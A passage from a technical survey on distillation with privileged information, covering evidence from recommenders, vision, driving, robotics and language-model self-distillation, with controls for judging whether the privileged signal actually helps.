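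The two largest gains come from extreme conditions. The version of CIFAR-10H in the table uses a wrong label whenever any annotator gave one, and neural networks supplied both the ImageNet-PI labels and their confidence in them. When half the labels are correct, z adds about 3 points on ImageNet-PI, which is probably closer to what an ordinary project with messy labels could expect. These results don't support generalized distillation, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that it barely differed from self-distillation on the same kind of data.

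### Later responses

The 2026 papers that discuss the criticism mostly accept it and adjust their designs. *AIDE* (2026), on automated coaching of motor skills, cites a warning that gains from differences in model capacity can be mistaken for gains from privileged information, and it uses the same architecture for every method in its experiments. *Longitudinal Risk Prediction in Mammography with Privileged History Distillation* (2026), where z is a patient's earlier examinations, cites Provodin and colleagues on how differences in architecture make it harder to tell how much of a gain comes from z.

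Work on language models has started to use similar controls. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) includes a control trained without the reference solution. Adding the solution gained at most about 3 further points in any of its three groups of problems. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), showing a strong teacher the solution lowered the student's average score from 53.6% to 51.2%. The literature review in *PG-SFT* (2026) lists other analyses in which privileged teachers biased the student's solutions or gave unstable gains. None of these papers reruns the four real datasets or disputes the null result there.

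### Controls for a convincing study

Someone who only wants the most accurate model needn't care whether a gain comes from z or from a deeper network. The source of the gain matters when z costs money to collect, or when others will copy the method with a different z. A study that credits z should include the following controls:

- Train the baseline until its score on validation data stops improving. It should get as much tuning as the student, and any claim about faster training should count the time spent on the teacher.
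- Run self-distillation with the same λ, the same T and the same unlabelled examples, since having more inputs to train on can help even without z.
- Repeat the whole procedure with z shuffled between examples. This keeps the architecture and the range of values in z but destroys any connection with the right answer. Zeros are a cheaper substitute, though they also change the scale of the inputs.
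- For distillation, try a teacher that gives the same answer to every example. This would have exposed the SARCOS result immediately.
- If the labels are noisy, test random name tags without the real z, because the tags can help on their own.
- Try the model that uses z with the average z filled in at test time. This needs no second training run, and on CIFAR-10H it did as well as TRAM.
- Vary the number of labelled examples, and report how many the baseline needs to match the student. "Worth 1,800 labels" is more useful than "8 points better", since a hospital can compare it with the price of labelling.
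- Repeat the experiment on different samples of training data as well as with different random starting weights. Ten runs on the same 300 images show how much the starting weights matter, but not whether the gain would appear with another 300.

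## What has the method gained in recommender, vision and other working systems?

Few companies run all of these controls, but companies can test a student on real customers, which the studies in the last section didn't do. The best-documented case is Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app.

### Taobao

Xu and colleagues applied privileged features distillation at two stages of Taobao's ranking. The early stage predicts clicks, and its privileged features were those that depend on both the user and the item. These are too slow to compute when the model runs. In a simulation, using them took about 830 times as long. The later stage predicts whether a click will lead to a purchase, and its privileged features described what the user did on the item's page.

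The table gives results for models trained on one day of impressions (11 billion) or 30 days of clicks (14 billion) and tested on the following day. The score is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. All students used λ = 0.5.

| Teacher | Clicks: teacher | Clicks: student | Purchases: teacher | Purchases: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 0.6625 | – | 0.9040 |
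| Sees only z | 0.6687 | 0.6637 | 0.9651 | 0.8965 |
| Larger network, no z | 0.6892 | 0.6704 | 0.9058 | 0.9052 |
| Sees x and z | 0.6921 | 0.6712 | 0.9901 | 0.9084 |
| Sees x and z, larger network | 0.7110 | 0.6745 | 0.9911 | 0.9082 |

The invented shop with cheap and expensive items is realistic. The teacher that used only z predicted purchases far better than the baseline, but its student did worse than the baseline. At λ = 0.9, the student's AUC fell to 0.8613.

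Xu and colleagues didn't run self-distillation, but their larger teacher without z partly substitutes for it. On purchases, that teacher's student gained 0.0012, while the student of the teacher with both x and z gained 0.0044, so z probably accounts for most of the larger gain. On clicks, a larger teacher network helped the student almost as much as z did.

Xu and colleagues also ran A/B tests, which give the old and new models to different users at the same time. Clicks rose by 5.0% at the early stage, but that student's teacher had both z and a larger network, so the test can't show how much each contributed. At the later stage the teacher had z and the same architecture as the student, and the conversion rate rose by 2.3%. This is the cleanest online evidence for privileged features, although they give no margin of error and say only that the test ran for a long period.

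The purchase result on Taobao looks odd next to the null result on Repeat Buyers, because both tasks predict purchases with x-and-z teachers, T = 1 and a label for every example. The results may differ because Taobao's purchase data are sparse. The model learns separate parameters for every user and item, but the 30 days contain only 70 million purchases by 278 million users, or about one for every four users. The models also pass through the data only once, so part of the gain may be faster learning, which Provodin and colleagues would not count as a lasting improvement. However, the gain didn't shrink with more data, and was 0.0053 with 60 days of clicks.

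### Recommenders in 2026

A recommender's logs also record what each user did next. In *Learning from the Future*, z is the list of items that a user chose after the one the model has to predict. The teacher and student are the same network, but different attention masks let the teacher use both earlier and later items and limit the student to earlier ones. The teacher learns from the hard labels, and the student learns only from the teacher's soft targets.

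The tests were offline, on Amazon reviews of video games and music and on Yelp reviews of businesses. Averaged over four measures of ranking quality, the method improved on SASRec, a standard recommender, by about 14% and on BERT4Rec by 36%. Some of the gain over BERT4Rec would probably have occurred without z, because the student trains on the task it will perform. BERT4Rec learns to fill gaps in a sequence from the items on both sides, then has to predict the next item from the past alone.

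The most useful control varied the share of later items given to the teacher. With none, the method reduces to self-distillation. As the share changed, the student's score rose and fell with the teacher's, which suggests that the later items matter.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OxygenREC-v2*, used the same kind of privileged signal z at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their model recommends an item by generating a short sequence of codes that identify it. In the last stage of training, the model generates recommendations and a copy of it scores each code. The copy also receives the user's next clicks, cart additions and purchases.

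The large headline gains, 1.6% to 4.4% more conversions and 2.8% to 6.8% more sales by value, come from tests of an earlier change, which tells the model whether to aim for a click, a cart addition or an order. The tests on five of the six parts of the site also measured that change. Only the test on product-detail pages included the privileged teacher. Sales there rose by 4.3% (p = 0.048), while conversions rose by a non-significant 0.6% and clicks didn't change. If the three measures are independent, the chance that at least one reaches that level by luck is about 14%. The same update also introduced a reward for generating the right codes, so even a real gain might not come from z.

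The offline ablation is more informative. The model's 512 best candidates included the right item 44.14% of the time with the teacher and 43.65% without it. The first candidate was right 5.64% of the time in both versions. The teacher and student are the same network, so a teacher without the future items would only repeat the student's predictions. The version without a teacher is therefore also a fair self-distillation control. The future items improved the top-512 result by about half a percentage point, but Tang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs.

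Another team led by a Xu, this one at Meta, tested *HME-PFD*, which uses z to route training examples among several small networks because z is often missing. They measured the model's cross-entropy divided by that of a constant prediction. Compared with a student that had no teacher, the method reduced this ratio by 0.06% to 0.09% on one advertising task and by 0.25% to 0.42% on another.

Most of this gain may come from distillation itself, with little from the routing. On the first task, the best routed version beat ordinary privileged features distillation by only 0.04%, and two of the five versions were slightly worse. Using four small networks instead of two made the model worse than one with no teacher. Xu and colleagues consider gains of this size meaningful for a large advertiser, but they tested only offline, and the differences between their designs are as large as the gains.

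### Missing cameras and microphones

Sensors provide a different kind of z, because training data can come from better equipment than the final product will have. In *Learning with Side Information through Modality Hallucination* (2016), Hoffman, Gupta and Darrell trained a system to find furniture and other objects in photographs of rooms. Their 1,449 images came with depth maps, which a normal camera can't record.

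They trained one network on colour images and another on depth maps. A third network started from the depth network's weights but received colour images, and an additional loss pushed its internal activations towards the depth network's. At test time, the system averaged the predictions of the colour network and the third network. The scores below are mean average precision, in percent, for two network designs.

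| | Smaller design | Larger design |
|---|---|---|
| Colour network alone | 26.6 | 29.9 |
| Two colour networks, averaged | 29.0 | 32.7 |
| Colour network and imitation of depth | 30.5 | 34.0 |

The middle row is a good control because averaging any two networks usually helps. Averaging accounts for more than 60% of the gain in both designs, which leaves about 1.4 points for the depth maps. Systems with a real depth map at test time scored between 41 and 47, but they also differed in other ways.

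Xue and colleagues later proposed a reason why such gains are small. They divide the features that determine the label into those present in both kinds of data and those present in only one. Suppose a microphone records a guitarist and a violinist, but the camera captures only the guitarist. A teacher that learns from the sound may rely on the violin, which a student watching the video can't learn to recognise. Their modality focusing hypothesis is that the student gains more when the teacher relies on shared features, however accurate the teacher is.

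In one example that combines pictures of digits with audio, a student that used only the audio reached 68.4% accuracy when trained alone and 70.1% with a stronger teacher that also used only the audio. Adding the pictures raised the teacher's accuracy from 84.6% to 91.6% but lowered the student's from 70.1% to 69.7%.

They then tested the hypothesis by ranking the teacher's internal channels by how much they reflected information shared by both kinds of data, and switching some of them off. In one task, an audio teacher helped a student recognise emotions from images of faces. The student scored 77.2% with the intact teacher, 78.3% when the least shared channels were removed, and 42.7% when the most shared ones were removed. On a larger collection of videos, removing the least shared channels added 0.6 to 1.3 points. So a badly chosen teacher can greatly harm the student, but focusing a reasonable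 teacher on shared features helps only a little.

In the linear model of Yang and colleagues, the privileged signal z helped even though it was independent of the student's input x, so the claim that only shared information transfers is too strong in general. However, z helped only with unlabelled examples, which Xue and colleagues didn't use in their experiments.

The criterion that Xie and colleagues proposed for such cases has a similar limit. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) points out that meeting the criterion implies a gain under the proof's assumptions, but only empirical evidence supports the claim that failing it means no gain.

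### An object tracker

The strongest controlled result in vision comes from *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances*. A tracker is given a box around an object in the first frame of a video and has to find that object in every later frame. It compares each frame with a few templates, which are small pictures of the object. The first template is exact but goes out of date as the object turns or the light changes. Later templates are more up to date, but the tracker crops them using its own predicted boxes, which may be wrong.

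Training videos have a correct box for every frame. In the experiment, the student received four templates from earlier frames, and the teacher received two of these plus exact crops from the current frame and a later one. The student learned to predict both the correct box and the teacher's internal representation of the frame. The table gives the tracking score (how well predicted boxes overlap the true ones, out of 100) on LaSOT, a collection of long videos, and on an extension with new kinds of objects.

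| Training | LaSOT | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 73.0 | 52.7 |
| Teacher with earlier templates only | 73.2 | 52.6 |
| Teacher with the current crop | 75.1 | 55.0 |
| Teacher with current and later crops | 75.4 | 55.4 |

The self-distillation control in the second row shows no real gain, so the improvement of more than two points comes from z, almost all of it from the current crop. The larger version of the tracker did slightly worse than a competing system on the extension.

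The current crop suits distillation because it is part of the student's own input. The student sees the whole frame but doesn't know where the object is. This tracker learned to find what the teacher was shown, which the student in the simulation with changing relevant features could not do.

### Security and medicine

Gains in other fields are smaller and less certain. Celik and colleagues tried three ways of using z in security systems, including distillation and SVM+. They reduced the error rate, compared with the same systems without z, by up to 7.7% for detecting networks of hijacked computers, 8.6% for malware traffic, 7.3% for classifying malware and 16.9% for recognising faces. These are relative reductions, so a cut of 7.3% would lower an error rate of 10% to about 9.3%. They warn that careless use of z can make detection worse.

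In *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation for Cost Preserving X Ray Inference*, an unusually careful medical study, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a student to recognise COVID-19 from a chest X-ray. Here z was a CT scan of the same patient, which shows more detail but costs more. Of the 510 patients, 113 had COVID-19. The student learned from every hard label and from the CT teacher's confident predictions.

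The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients, on which random guessing scores 0.5. Of 16 versions of the method, 15 beat the baseline, by 0.020 on average, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of versions tested.

Ma and colleagues then preregistered a fairer test. They trained 240 more baselines so they could use validation data to pick the best of 16 runs for each method, on each split and random seed. The student scored 0.037 higher than the baselines, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.007 to 0.068 across patients. But the baselines scored only about 0.62, and every model performed at chance on X-rays from a different source. The method seems to have helped the student learn something about this collection of images that didn't carry over to others.

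The CT scans may also have worked, unexpectedly, by giving some patients more weight in training. The teacher was confident about most training patients, and its confident predictions agreed with the recorded diagnoses. For these patients the additional target repeats the hard label, so they count for more in the loss. Lapin and colleagues found the same effect in SVM+, where z only redistributes weight among the training examples. Ordinary distillation, in which the student matches the CT teacher's softened predictions for every patient, gave no gain.

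### How much of the teacher's advantage reaches the student

The table compares each student with a baseline and with a model that has z. The last column gives the student's gain over the baseline as a share of the gap between the baseline and the model with z. The two sentiment tasks come from Xie and colleagues, who used text transcripts as z for students that received only video or only audio.

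| Task | Baseline | Student | Model with z | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao, clicks | 0.6625 | 0.6712 | 0.6921 | 29% |
| Taobao, purchases | 0.9040 | 0.9084 | 0.9901 | 5% |
| Object tracking (LaSOT) | 73.0 | 75.4 | 88.2 | 16% |
| Sentiment from video | 62.3 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 11% |
| Sentiment from audio | 59.4 | 61.7 | 71.9 | 18% |
| Labelling room photographs | 46.4 | 47.8 | 51.0 | 31% |

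The last row, from Xue and colleagues, has the highest share, but self-distillation did slightly better on the same photographs.

The two Taobao tasks differ in what z contains. In one, z includes the user's recent clicks in the item's category. These follow from the user's history and the category, and the student sees a version of both but mainly lacks the time to combine them. In the purchase task, z describes what the user did on the item's page. This can't be known before the click, so the student can't learn most of the teacher's advantage.

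In these studies, recommender students have recovered at most about half of their teachers' gain over the baseline. The teacher in *Learning from the Future*, which had access to the whole future, ranked video games about 20% better than the baseline, and the student gained about half as much. Students recovered a much smaller share for clicks and cart additions in Amazon's search logs. Outside recommendation, the student in the arousal study sometimes outperformed its teacher.

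Even a small share can be valuable. The 5% in the purchase task corresponds to the 2.3% rise in conversions at Taobao, and the student takes no more compute to run than the old model.

### What practitioners add to the recipe

Taobao trains the teacher and student together, which saves time. For the click task, Xu and colleagues at Taobao trained the baseline in 9.2 hours. Training the larger teacher and then the student took 18.4 hours, while training both together took 14.3 hours. Much of the remaining time went to the tables of numbers that represent users and items, so they had the teacher and student share most of these tables. This cut the time to 10.3 hours and lowered the student's AUC from 0.6751 to 0.6745.

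Sharing the tables also makes the gain harder to interpret. The tables learn from the teacher's errors as well as the student's, so z can influence the student without passing through the soft targets, much as it does in TRAM. In the purchase task, sharing raised the student's AUC from 0.9069 to 0.9082.

Taobao's rule that the distillation loss must not change the teacher guards against the teacher becoming less informative. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* describes an experiment in which rewarding agreement between teacher and student had this effect, until the teacher carried little more information than the student.

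When the teacher and student are the same network, there is a second danger. A mistake in one training step becomes the target for the next step, and the network can end up confirming its own errors. The tracker and *Learning from the Future* therefore use an averaged teacher, whose weights $\bar\theta$ follow the student's weights θ slowly:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \rho\,\bar\theta + (1-\rho)\,\theta.$$

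The tracker uses ρ = 0.99925, which averages over roughly the last 1,300 steps. Averaging only makes the targets steadier. The tracker's control teacher, which saw only earlier templates, was also averaged and produced almost no gain.

The tracker also needed a separate network, used only during training, to translate between the student's and teacher's representations. The student and teacher receive different templates, so their representations shouldn't be identical. A version that forced them to match directly scored 73.3, barely above the baseline, while the version with the translating network scored 75.4.

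The most common addition is a gate, which reduces or removes the teacher's influence on some examples. The tracker has correct boxes during training, so it can check both models. Writing $u_t$ and $u_s$ for the overlap of the teacher's and student's boxes with the true one, it weights each example by

$$\min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{u_t-u_s}{0.1}\Big)\Big)\cdot\sqrt{u_t}.$$

If the teacher's overlap is 0.64 and the student's is 0.58, the weight is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the student is at least as accurate as the teacher, the weight is zero. This weighting raised the LaSOT score only from 75.0 to 75.4, which suggests that most of the teacher's targets were already usable.

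Gates matter more for recommenders. In *Learning from the Future*, the gate drops the examples on which the teacher and student disagree most. On the video-game data, the best setting dropped a fifth of the examples and scored about 7% higher than distilling on all of them. The full method beat the baseline by 9.5% on that measure, so without the gate it would have gained only 2% or 3%. On Yelp the gate made little difference. Disagreement is a crude signal because a large gap can mean either that the student's inputs can't support the teacher's prediction or that the student hasn't learned to make it yet. The gate therefore recalculates its threshold for every batch.

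Tang and colleagues use the teacher's uncertainty to decide how the student learns from it. Where the teacher is confident, its score raises or lowers the probability of the student's chosen code. Where the teacher is very uncertain, the student copies its whole distribution, which preserves several plausible choices. Applying each rule to only the 20% of positions that fit it best worked better than covering all positions. With full coverage, the model's first candidate was right 5.42% of the time, compared with 5.64% with no teacher.

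A teacher's confidence is a poor guide to which of its targets a student should learn from when the teacher uses signals the student will never have. Taobao's purchase teacher had an AUC of 0.99 and was presumably confident about most clicks. A gate that kept the teacher's targets wherever it was confident would have kept many of those the student was least able to predict.

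## What changes when the student must act step by step?

In most of the examples so far, the student's prediction had no effect on its next input. A program that misreads one biopsy still receives the same next one. But a car's steering affects what its camera sees a moment later, so a student that drives can get into situations missing from its training data. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second, each with a 1% chance of being a mistake it can't recover from. Its error rate on recorded drives would look excellent, but its chance of getting through ten seconds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

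### A driving teacher that sees the map

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, trained a driving system in CARLA, an open-source traffic simulator. The simulator holds the exact position of everything on the road, so z was an overhead map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The teacher learned from four hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. It took the map, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and predicted a few points on the road to steer towards. The student learned to predict the same points using the image from a single forward-facing camera instead of the map.

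Driving from images requires learning to see and learning to act, and Chen and colleagues wanted to separate the two. The table gives the percentage of routes completed in a town and weather that the system had not trained on.

| Training | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Student copies the autopilot directly | 20 |
| Student copies the teacher on recorded drives | 16 |
| Same, but on the student's own drives | 64 |
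| Recorded drives, with targets for all four commands | 96 |
| Student's own drives, with targets for all four commands | 100 |

Replacing the autopilot with a teacher that sees the map did not improve the student on its own. The gain came from using a teacher program that, unlike a recording, can provide the right steering from any position, including halfway onto the pavement after a mistake by the student. The program can also provide the right response to every command at every moment, so the student learns what to do if it suddenly has to turn right in the middle of a left turn.

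The 20% in the first row is a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues note that earlier systems relied on adding noise to the recorded drives, which their direct version did not do. One of those earlier systems completed 92% of the same routes. The advantage of their method is more convincing in dense traffic, where it completed 85% of routes in new weather, compared with 67% for that earlier system.

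A student that predicted the map from the image and then drove by the predicted map completed 32% of routes, or 62% with noise in the training drives, while the student that copied the teacher's decisions completed 100%. Lopez-Paz and colleagues rejected the same idea, predicting z from x, for biopsy reports.

In a later version of the simulator, the student completed 94% of routes in regular traffic in familiar weather, and the teacher 95%. In new weather the student fell to 62%, while the teacher, whose map does not change with the weather, stayed at 93%. The student had learned to act almost as well as its teacher, and most of the remaining gap came from perception. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes Roach, a later CARLA expert that learned to drive from privileged information and that two other driving systems then used.

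### A robot that works out what it is standing on

In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk over varied ground. In their simulator, z was 17 numbers, including friction, the weight of the load and the strength of each motor. A small network compressed these to eight numbers. A controller then learned to walk using these eight numbers and the robot's joint sensors. It was trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward, here for moving forward smoothly.

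A real robot can't measure friction directly, but the difference between how its joints move and what the controller commanded depends on the ground and the load. The student therefore estimates the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. Kumar and colleagues trained the student on walks the robot made using the student's own estimates. Walks made using the true numbers would have been nearly faultless, with no examples of a robot that had misjudged the ground.

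| Controller, in simulation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained without z to cope with all conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 original numbers | 56.5% |
| Estimates the eight compressed numbers (RMA) | 73.5% |
| Has the true eight numbers | 76.2% |

The student closed 80% of the gap between the controller without z and the one that always had it, far more than the 5% to 31% in the examples from recommendation and vision. The robot's own movements reveal most of the information in z that matters for walking. A student that tried to estimate the original 17 numbers did worse than a controller that ignored z, probably because different combinations of load and motor strength can produce the same movements.

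The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of z, because the controller in the first row also lacked the half second of history. Kumar and colleagues say that a single controller with the history as a direct input walked unnaturally and performed poorly, but they give no figures.

### The imitation gap

The robot gets information about the ground just by walking on it. In other tasks, the student must take a deliberate action to get information the teacher already has, and the teacher never needs to take that action.

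Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and looking behind them first reduces the reward by 0.1. The teacher knows where the prize is, so it opens the correct door and earns 1. A student that copies the teacher sees it open the left door in half of the cases and the right door in the other half, but can't tell the cases apart. It therefore learns to pick a door at random and earns 0.5 on average. The student could earn 0.9 by looking first, but it doesn't learn to do this because the teacher never looks.

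Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this difference between the teacher's behaviour and what the student learns from it the imitation gap. Write $\pi_T(a\mid x,z)$ for the probability that the teacher takes action a, where x is everything the student has observed so far. They prove that if the student is flexible enough and learns by cross-entropy, it ends up with

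$$\pi_S(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_T(a\mid x,z)\;\big|\;x\big],$$

the teacher's behaviour averaged over the values of z that are possible given x. This follows from the linearity of cross-entropy in its target, as the blended target did.

Collier and colleagues derived the same formula for single predictions, but its meaning is different here. The average of the teacher's probabilities is the best possible prediction from a biopsy image, but it is a poor plan for the doors, because the student could look first, which makes z irrelevant. Letting the student act during training, which helped so much in driving, doesn't fix this. If the student ever looked, the teacher's labels would indicate the right door, but at the start those labels are never to look.

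Weihs and colleagues tested a harsher version with several doors. One door gives a reward of 1 to anyone who enters a code, which the student has to find by trial and error. One of the others gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the teacher knows which is which. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher has an expected reward of −0.67. In their experiment, imitation scored −0.59, and combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17. Continuing with reinforcement learning after imitation does not solve the problem, because the student must first unlearn opening the other doors and then find the code by chance.

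### Closing the gap

Adding a reward to the training objective can correct the student where the teacher's behaviour doesn't suit it, much as hard labels can correct a teacher's soft targets. Suppose training maximises the reward minus β times the imitation loss. If the student looks first with probability q, its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.4q, and the part of its imitation loss that depends on q is −log(1 − q). The best choice is q = 1 − 2.5β. At β = 0.1 the student looks 75% of the time and earns 0.8, and from β = 0.4 upwards it never looks. The fixed mixture helps, but the imitation loss still reduces the student's reward at the one point where the teacher is a bad guide.

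Weihs and colleagues therefore vary the weight on imitation from moment to moment. They train an auxiliary student purely by imitation and measure the divergence d between its predictions and the teacher's. The weight on imitation is $e^{-\alpha d}$, and the remaining weight goes to the reward. At the start of the door problem, the auxiliary student guesses where the teacher is certain, so d = log 2 and, with α = 5, the weight on imitation is 1/32. Once the student has looked, imitation is easy, so d is zero and the weight is 1. The student would look first 92% of the time and earn 0.87.

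In the harsher version with the code, this method earned the maximum of 1. The table gives success rates in percent for two more realistic tasks, in which a simulated robot uses its camera to navigate a home. The teacher always knows the shortest path.

| | Go to given coordinates | Find an object of a given type |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 79.0 | 31.6 |
| Imitation alone | 76.7 | 13.6 |
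| Fixed mixture | 78.2 | 19.8 |
| Adaptive weight | 88.2 | 29.9 |

When the robot has the coordinates, it already has most of what the teacher knows, and imitation does nearly as well as reinforcement learning. When it has to search for the object, copying a teacher that walks straight there cuts the success rate by more than half. The adaptive weight recovered nearly all of that loss, but the student finished no better than one that had ignored the teacher. It did learn faster, reaching 22.7% success after a tenth of the training, against 11.1% for the student that ignored the teacher.

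Another remedy is to give z only to the critic, a network used during training to estimate how much reward will follow from each action. The student never copies anyone. For the doors, a critic that knows where the prize is would score the student's options like this:

| | Open left | Open right | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize on the left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prize on the right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
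| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The student can't tell the first two rows apart, so it learns from the average, which favours looking. The critic causes no imitation gap because it estimates the reward the student's own behaviour will earn, while a teacher shows what someone with z would do. The critic also needs what the student has seen as input, because a student that has looked earns more on average than one that hasn't. The drawbacks are that the method requires a reward and that the student has to try looking before the critic can learn the value of looking.

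### One language model in both roles

A language model also acts step by step. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *PR-OPD* (2026), which presents a method for language-model agents, traces the current use of privileged information in language models to privileged teachers in robotics as well as to Vapnik.

On-policy self-distillation does this with a single model. In the version by Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, x is a mathematics problem and z is a worked solution. The student is the model with only the problem in its prompt. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and its prompt also contains the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. Training repeats three steps:

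1. The student writes an answer, $\hat y$.
2. The teacher reads the same answer and, at every position, gives its probabilities for the next token. It writes nothing itself.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss for one answer of N tokens is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(s_n\,\|\,p_n),$$

where $s_n$ is the teacher's soft target for the token at position n, $p_n$ is the student's prediction for it and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both depend on the problem and on what the student has written before that position, and $s_n$ also depends on the solution. Zhao and colleagues divide the sum by N and average it over answers that the student has written. In the terms used so far, λ is 1, since the solution reaches the student only through the teacher's probabilities.

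Suppose the student is differentiating 3x² + 2x − 5 and has written "6x". For the next token, the student gives "+" and "−" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher, which is given the solution, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. This position adds 0.37 to the loss, while positions where the two agree add almost nothing. Reinforcement learning would give the whole answer a single reward, which wouldn't show which token was wrong.

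The largest divergences were often on connecting words that reflect style, so Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one token in the vocabulary could contribute. They also compared the two directions of the divergence on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, using the smallest model. After 100 training steps, the form above had raised accuracy from 36.7% to 41.1%, while swapping the student's and teacher's places had lowered it to 35.0%. The form above pushes the student to give probability to every option that is likely under the teacher, whereas the swapped form lets it concentrate on one.

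### Why the student's own text?

When the teacher assigns probabilities to the student's own text, they apply to the mistakes the student actually makes. Having the student copy answers written by the teacher would be simpler, but a teacher that has seen the solution begins with the right method, so the student would only learn to continue from good beginnings. On its own, the student will sometimes begin badly, and it would have no examples of what to do next.

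Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested this on a task that required choosing the right software tool for a request. With the same teacher, learning from a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, which trains on the recorded answers as hard labels, but consistently worse than learning on the student's own answers.

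Training on the student's own text doesn't remove the imitation gap. After any given beginning, the student still learns the average of what the teacher would do across the possible solutions. The gap matters less in mathematics, because the solution follows from the problem and a capable enough student could have worked it out. A solution used as z is then like a report that an oncologist wrote from the image alone, and it can help only by making the answer easier to learn.

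### Gains in mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, on up to 30,000 problems. They compared the method with fine-tuning on the solutions and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones relative to the rest. The table shows average accuracy (%) on three mathematics competitions for each model size, in billions of parameters.

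| | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation, step 100 | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| Self-distillation, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning on the solutions made every model worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions being short, which trained the models to reason less. Self-distillation used the same solutions and avoided this. Its gain is large for the smallest model, but for the other two it is 2 or 3 points at the best checkpoint, and 0.2 and 1.6 points at step 100. The best checkpoint for each competition was chosen by its score on that same competition, which inflates every method's results. Each AIME also has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

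Another team has reproduced the result. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, trained the same three sizes with the full solution as z and gained 8.0, 3.2 and 4.5 points, again at the best checkpoints. But these gains may not come from the solution. The teacher scored answers in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, while the student wrote in the ordinary mode, so the two would have differed even without z. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that the solution to a different problem can work better than the solution to the problem at hand.

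Self-distillation also needs far less generated text. Zhao and colleagues sampled one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens. In their critical review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) point out that this doesn't make each training step faster. At an equal budget on the largest of the three models, they cite 20.6 seconds per step for self-distillation and 11.2 for GRPO, so the time saved comes from needing fewer steps.

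Training requires neither a worked solution nor a larger model. In SDPO, a sister method that Robert and Qader describe, z is feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from running its code. Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, sample several answers as in GRPO, use the shortest correct one as z, and train on the opening of the longest wrong one. An advantage of this z is that the student has already produced it unaided. Added to GRPO, the method scored 65.6% with the largest model, 1.6 points above GRPO and 0.8 above self-distillation with solutions. With the smaller models, solutions written by others worked better overall.

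### New facts and skills

Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach a model new things without damaging its existing abilities. Here z was an example of a good response to the same prompt. In one experiment, they trained the model on questions about Wikipedia articles it had never seen, which covered natural disasters in 2025. The 7-billion-parameter model then answered new questions, including indirect ones such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid.

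| | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Given the right article at test time | 91% | 100% |

The student recovered almost all of the advantage of a model that keeps z. Nobody can deduce the details of an earthquake from a question about it, but those details are the same every time the question comes up, so the student can store them in its weights. The rule that a student can't learn what its input doesn't reveal still applies to information that is new each time, such as the pathologist's report on the next patient, which training can't store in advance.

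Fine-tuning also tends to erase older skills. On three specialised tasks, self-distillation was the only method tested that learned the new task without a significant loss on general tests. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions that had answers but no reasoning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

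The teacher's quality depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did better by four and seven points. Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning. The student also picked up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", until Shenfeld and colleagues excluded the first few tokens from the loss.

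### Learning from an agent that hides its reasoning

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, worked on agents, which use software tools over many steps. The developers of the strongest models often reveal what an agent did but not the reasoning behind it. Penaloza and colleagues recorded successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, and gave the actions to the teacher as z. They also added a reward for completing the task, as the imitation gap suggests one should. Their version of on-policy self-distillation maximises

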